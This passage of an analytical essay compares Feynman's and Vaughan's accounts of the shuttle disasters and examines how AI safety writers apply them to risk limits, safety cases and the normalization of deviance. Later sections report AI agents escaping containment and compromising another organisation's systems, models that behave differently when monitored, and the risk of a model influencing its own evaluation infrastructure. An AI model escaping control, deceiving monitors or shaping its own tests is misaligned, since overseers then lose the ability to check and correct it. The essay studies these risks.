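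The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules." In her account, engineers and managers came to accept the erosion together. She called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually treat a departure from what they expected as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

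*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains why the warnings were hard to read at the time. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage occurred in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them to return, such as the cold of January 1985. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flying for problems it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine.

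Vaughan also explains why four levels of review did not help. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team for their information, so if the team judged the erosion safe, later judgments were based on that one. She calls this "structural secrecy," because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it. Unlike NASA's safety staff, the software testers could run their own tests to challenge the conclusions of the team they were checking, so the software's good record fits her account at least as well as Feynman's.

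The House committee's findings give Vaughan's view considerable support. After ten hearings with 60 witnesses, the committee concluded that all levels of shuttle management had received information about the joint, including at least one detailed briefing at NASA headquarters. The review for Challenger's flight had followed the established procedure. Nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month repair programme. The committee concluded that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, not poor communication, as the Rogers Commission had found.

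Feynman's examples also support this. The test with the cut ring, the erosion formula and the conversion of running times were all technical arguments, and engineers must have done much of the work behind them. A manager who listened carefully to those engineers would have heard that the shuttle was safe.

But a shared belief does not explain the final months, when engineers were writing letters with phrases like "HELP!" and "RED ALERT," or the night before the launch, when managers overruled them. Not everyone followed the rules, either. The engine parts were one exception, and the House committee also found that NASA waived its own launch criteria on the morning of the accident without a valid technical reason.

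Vaughan's explanation better fits the early period, when NASA came to accept erosion and few people objected. Feynman's better fits the last stage. By 1985 some engineers had changed their minds, but they were arguing against years of approvals that many of their colleagues had supported. Both explanations include schedule pressure as a cause. Feynman wrote that engineers often could not work fast enough to meet both the original standards and the launch dates, so NASA altered the standards.

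### What the Columbia inquiry found

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost Columbia that year, describes much the same history for the shuttle's external tank. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. Yet on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that crews had to replace more than 300. As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to see foam falling from the tank as a repair job between flights rather than a danger.

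In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that connect the tank to the orbiter and hit one of the boosters. At the next Flight Readiness Review, managers argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. According to their slides, the chance of losing more foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights." The Board remarked that it would have been just as accurate to say the chance was as high as before. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again, but the Board counted losses there on about 10% of flights. NASA scheduled two more launches before the deadline for explaining the problem, and the second was Columbia's last flight.

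The inquiry also found a counterpart to the erosion model in Crater, a program engineers used while Columbia was in orbit to estimate the damage from the foam. They reported that their analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it thought it was rigorous, and the summary that reached the team running the mission left out the doubts. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused and expected them to prove that the foam was a threat, which was hard to do without the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof in 1986.

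The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mostly adopted Vaughan's explanation. It objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because players of that game know they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff thought each launch was safe. This is a fair description of their state of mind, but it does not answer Feynman's point that a safe flight is poor evidence that the next will be safe. He had also written that officials "fooled themselves." His criticism did not depend on hindsight, because anyone at the reviews could have pointed out before the accident that a ring designed not to erode had no safety factor once it eroded.

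The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her account than it seems, because she worked on its staff and, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The flight records are better evidence because they show, regardless of theory, that foam loss went from forbidden to routine. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had left. There was therefore little sign before Columbia's last launch that managers were ignoring alarmed engineers, which fits Vaughan's account better than Feynman's.

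After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. In the part of its report called *Why The Accident Occurred*, the Board found that NASA had set up the office without that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

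## How AI safety writers use the appendix

AI safety writers mostly cite the appendix for the two estimates of shuttle risk and for the passage on eroded seals. They usually report Feynman's words correctly, but several of their conclusions go beyond what he wrote. They rarely mention his praise for the software testing, although that testing is closer to what many of them propose than anything else in the appendix.

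### The two estimates and acceptable risk

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday." Price cites Challenger's engineers as experts whose warnings were unwelcome, and he uses the two estimates of the shuttle's reliability to ask how safe advanced AI should be.

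Price writes that NASA's management "aimed for" a risk of 1 in 100,000, but according to the appendix, management claimed the shuttle already had that risk. The difference matters because an organisation can have a target and know it hasn't met it. Feynman had complained about the same ambiguity between target and actual risk in NASA's 1985 safety analysis.

The mistake barely affects Price's argument, which depends on the size of the disaster. Challenger killed seven people, while an AI catastrophe might kill eight billion, so he suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity.

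The appendix sets no such standard. Feynman did not object to astronauts accepting a risk of about 1 in 100 if they knew about it, and he asked NASA for honesty rather than a particular level of safety. The airline figure does not follow from Price's principle either. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, compared with 0.00007 for a shuttle crew of seven at 1 in 100,000. To match the shuttle's expected deaths, the AI risk would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion. Price also does not specify whether his limit applies to each model, each year or the whole development of AI.

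*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes risk limits that regulators would enforce. A developer would have to present evidence that its work keeps each serious risk below a set limit, so regulators would not have to prove danger. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring that the chance of AI escaping human control be no more than 1 in 100,000, the same number that NASA's managers gave as their estimate of the shuttle's risk of failure. A developer that claimed to meet this limit without evidence would repeat NASA's mistake, so the proposal depends on whether anyone could show that a model met it.

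Testing alone could not show that a risk is below Wasil and colleagues' limit because, as Feynman said of the shuttle, measuring a risk that low would take "an inordinate number of tests." The limit also has no time period, unlike the nuclear rule they cite as a precedent, which requires a reactor's design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

Some AI safety writers would add evidence to a safety case about how developers trained a model and how it works inside. In one proposed test, examiners give a developer perhaps 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring. The developer has to identify these from their internal workings alone. Even if 50 of the models were deceptive and the developer found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of deception the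 examiners knew how to create. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

A developer could combine all this evidence into one argument, but a 1% chance of a mistake in that argument could easily add more risk than the limit allows, which is the problem Ord and colleagues describe. A regulator could still use the limit to reject developers whose evidence clearly falls short, but not to certify that a powerful model's risk was below 1 in 100,000.

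In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses numbers from aviation more cautiously. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie treats this target only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no failure rates to start from, no complete list of possible failures and no stable system to measure. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible harm is more severe.

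The lack of failure rates for AI is a serious objection to any comparison with the shuttle's numbers. Price replies that the difference is "one of degree," since there were no large statistical trials in the Challenger case either. He is right that people often have to make decisions using experts' rough estimates, but the appendix he cites includes Ullian's count of failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Those rockets were not shuttles, so Feynman needed judgment to apply the count, but it let him tell which of two very different estimates was more plausible. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can check experts' conflicting estimates of that risk in a similar way.

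### Eroded seals and uneventful releases

Wasil and colleagues also quote Feynman's argument that erosion was a warning, and that surviving it once did not guarantee surviving it again. They conclude that a poorly understood part of a system is itself a source of risk, which is very close to what Feynman wrote. Navaie also uses the appendix accurately, but cites it only once, in a list of five sources on disasters that followed ignored anomalies.

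The passage is harder to apply to AI than to rockets. Engineers had designed the O-rings not to erode, so any erosion was clearly a fault. Developers train a language model rather than design its internal workings, and they often have no such expectation of what should happen inside it. Feynman wrote that surviving a danger before was no guarantee of surviving it again unless the danger was "completely understood." If this standard applied to every unexplained feature of a model, nobody could release one. He was willing to trust the shuttle's software because independent testers rarely found errors in it, but programmers had written every line of that software, which is not true of a trained model.

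*Moonshot Safety: What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, compares releases of AI models to shuttle flights with eroded seals. It argues that each release without a catastrophe makes it easier to release the next model without adequate testing. Its main example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The post reports the two shuttle estimates correctly, but it says that information about the risk "flowed upward" at NASA. In his 1987 lecture, Feynman said there was "no information coming up from the engineers to the management." The post's version, which is Vaughan's rather than Feynman's, is probably closer to the truth, since the House committee found that all levels of shuttle management had heard about the joint.

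Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in more detail in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, and base it on Vaughan. They cite the Rogers Commission's report but not the appendix. They argue that AI companies have the conditions that led to Challenger and other disasters: competitive pressure, confidence based on past success, organisational divisions that keep information from decision makers, and weak independent oversight. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, companies take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound.

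Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest tracking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety information, which would point to learning, or after competitive events, which would point to normalization of deviance.

An uneventful release can be evidence of safety. People may use a popular model millions of times, far more than the shuttle's 135 flights, and if very little goes wrong, ordinary kinds of harm are probably rare. This is weaker evidence about rare disasters, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Feynman objected to treating flights with erosion as proof of safety, not to counting successes, and his own estimate relied on a count of flights. The comparison therefore needs an AI equivalent of erosion, something that developers tried to prevent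 but that happened anyway.

The main example in *Moonshot Safety* is a Claude model helping to debug its own tests. This is a weakness in the inspection, not evidence that the model malfunctioned. Barkett and colleagues have a better example in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their containment and compromised another organisation's working computer systems. The containment was meant to prevent this, so it is little comfort that no catastrophe followed. Whether it was also an example of normalization depends on whether OpenAI fixed the cause or came to accept such escapes.

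Barkett and colleagues point out that an engineer can measure erosion on an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a fault. They think this makes the problem worse, because companies cannot correct faults they cannot see. But this uncertainty also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company is ignoring warnings.

AI developers have another reason to be careful about relying on past success. NASA flew much the same booster joint on every mission, so earlier flights gave at least some information about the next one. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and developers can learn little about those from the predecessor's good record.

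### The model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in the card that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it.

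*Moonshot Safety* quotes this disclosure accurately but leaves out why Anthropic thought the risk was not significant. Anthropic believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The post also quotes Anthropic as "actively monitoring" the risk but omits that Anthropic was developing mitigations. However, Anthropic's failure to find evidence is only as reliable as the tests it used, and the model had helped maintain some of Anthropic's tests.

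According to the post, nobody independently verified the parts of the infrastructure the model had worked on. The system card's discussion of the problem does not mention such a check, but the card describes other reviews. An internal stress-testing team critiqued the findings about the model's capabilities before Anthropic decided which safeguards it needed. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, partly using its own measurements of the model. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. Reviewing a company's conclusions is useful, but it does not replace checking the code a model has changed.

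The post is less accurate in describing ASL-4, the next level in Anthropic's system of safeguards, as still undefined in April 2026. The February system card had already described a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the most relevant risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels, while keeping the security it already used for Opus 4.6.

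The same system card contains a closer parallel to the shuttle's weakening standards. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold if its test scores were low enough, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that cutoff. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools. NASA had similarly found new reasons to approve its turbine blades when they no longer met the old rule. But while NASA had added no comparable requirement for the blades, Anthropic also wrote the sabotage report that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold, so that it would not have to depend on such a subjective judgment.

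*Moonshot Safety* proposes that a separate team, using a different model or no AI, should check any part of the testing system that the evaluated model has worked on. It also calls for giving outside evaluators at least 60 business days and an independent body the power to halt progress. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic with publishing the problem but similarly called for independent evaluators "with real authority."

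The post bases its proposals largely on the Apollo programme, although Jones traces NASA's neglect of risk analysis to a decision made during Apollo. The appendix describes a better precedent, a separate group that tested the shuttle's software as a sceptical customer would. Navaie's early results suggest that such checking is rare in alignment research. In a pilot sample of 10 papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

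Outside evaluators already had some access when the post appeared. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in its report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

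This partly answers the complaint in the post, since outsiders could examine the companies' strongest models and publish what they found. But it was a pilot exercise, and access to a model does not give outsiders the power to halt its release.

### Risk estimates inside AI companies

NASA's managers estimated a far lower risk than their engineers did, but some leaders of AI companies have publicly given very high estimates. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. OpenAI's Sam Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us." The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

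Amodei's estimate is at least 10,000 times the NASA managers' figure. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the same statement as the chief executives, and Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Their views are weak evidence of what the companies' current staff think, but they show no sign of the gap between managers and engineers that Feynman found at NASA. His suggestion that managers exaggerated safety to secure funding also does not fit executives who publicize the danger.

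Barkett and colleagues reply that an organisation can know about a risk and still gradually accept it. They add that warnings about AI are part of some companies' brand, so those companies may lose little by being frank in public.

The estimates also differ in scope, since Amodei was talking about the future of AI and NASA's managers were talking about the risk of a single flight. The closest equivalent to a flight is the release of a particular model, and companies can be much more reassuring about that, as Anthropic was about Opus 4.6. Managers and staff could therefore agree about the long-term danger and still disagree about whether to release the next model.

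There is little public evidence about such disagreements. In the survey on Opus 4.6, some respondents thought the model could already do an entry-level researcher's job with sufficiently powerful tools, a more worrying view than Anthropic's overall conclusion. But Anthropic published this itself, whereas Feynman had to ask NASA's engineers to write down their estimates. Barkett and colleagues also point to researchers who left AI companies and said products had taken priority over safety. Those who leave are probably more worried than those who stay, so their accounts cannot show how common the concern is.

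### Organisations or models

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that much AI safety research looks for safety in the wrong place. They open with Feynman's ice-water demonstration, though they wrongly say he gave it to Congress rather than the Rogers Commission. The demonstration helped explain how the seal failed, but they are more interested in why NASA missed the risk, and they draw on Vaughan's work to answer that.

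They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who build and operate it, because accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Good test scores therefore cannot show that an AI system is safe in use. They give the example of a model that selected patients for extra medical care, using past spending to measure how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients in the United States for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

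The appendix supports much of this view, since Feynman looked beyond the boosters for weaknesses in NASA as a whole. Kroll and colleagues also warn against trusting a manufacturer's claim that its component is very unlikely to fail. Rocketdyne's low estimate of its own engines' chance of failure is a good example.

But Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about the risk of disaster "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions distract from how harm arises in real systems. Price had already answered a similar complaint by arguing that good regulation must address both short-term and long-term risks.

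Feynman studied existing machines with known faults, much as Kroll and colleagues recommend. However, Ullian's estimate concerned a disaster that had not yet happened, and NASA officials dismissed it because they considered the shuttle different from earlier rockets. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for the lessons of past accidents to apply. If so, those lessons should apply to possible catastrophes as well as to everyday harms. The Hugging Face incident also involved real agents and computer systems, so at least some of the concern about losing control of AI is no longer hypothetical.

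Some AI safety writers offer practical advice that is useful whichever risks a company worries about. They caution that appointing an official critic achieves little if the critic lacks independence, information or influence over decisions. Thiokol's engineers were allowed to object to the launch, but their managers made the decision without them.
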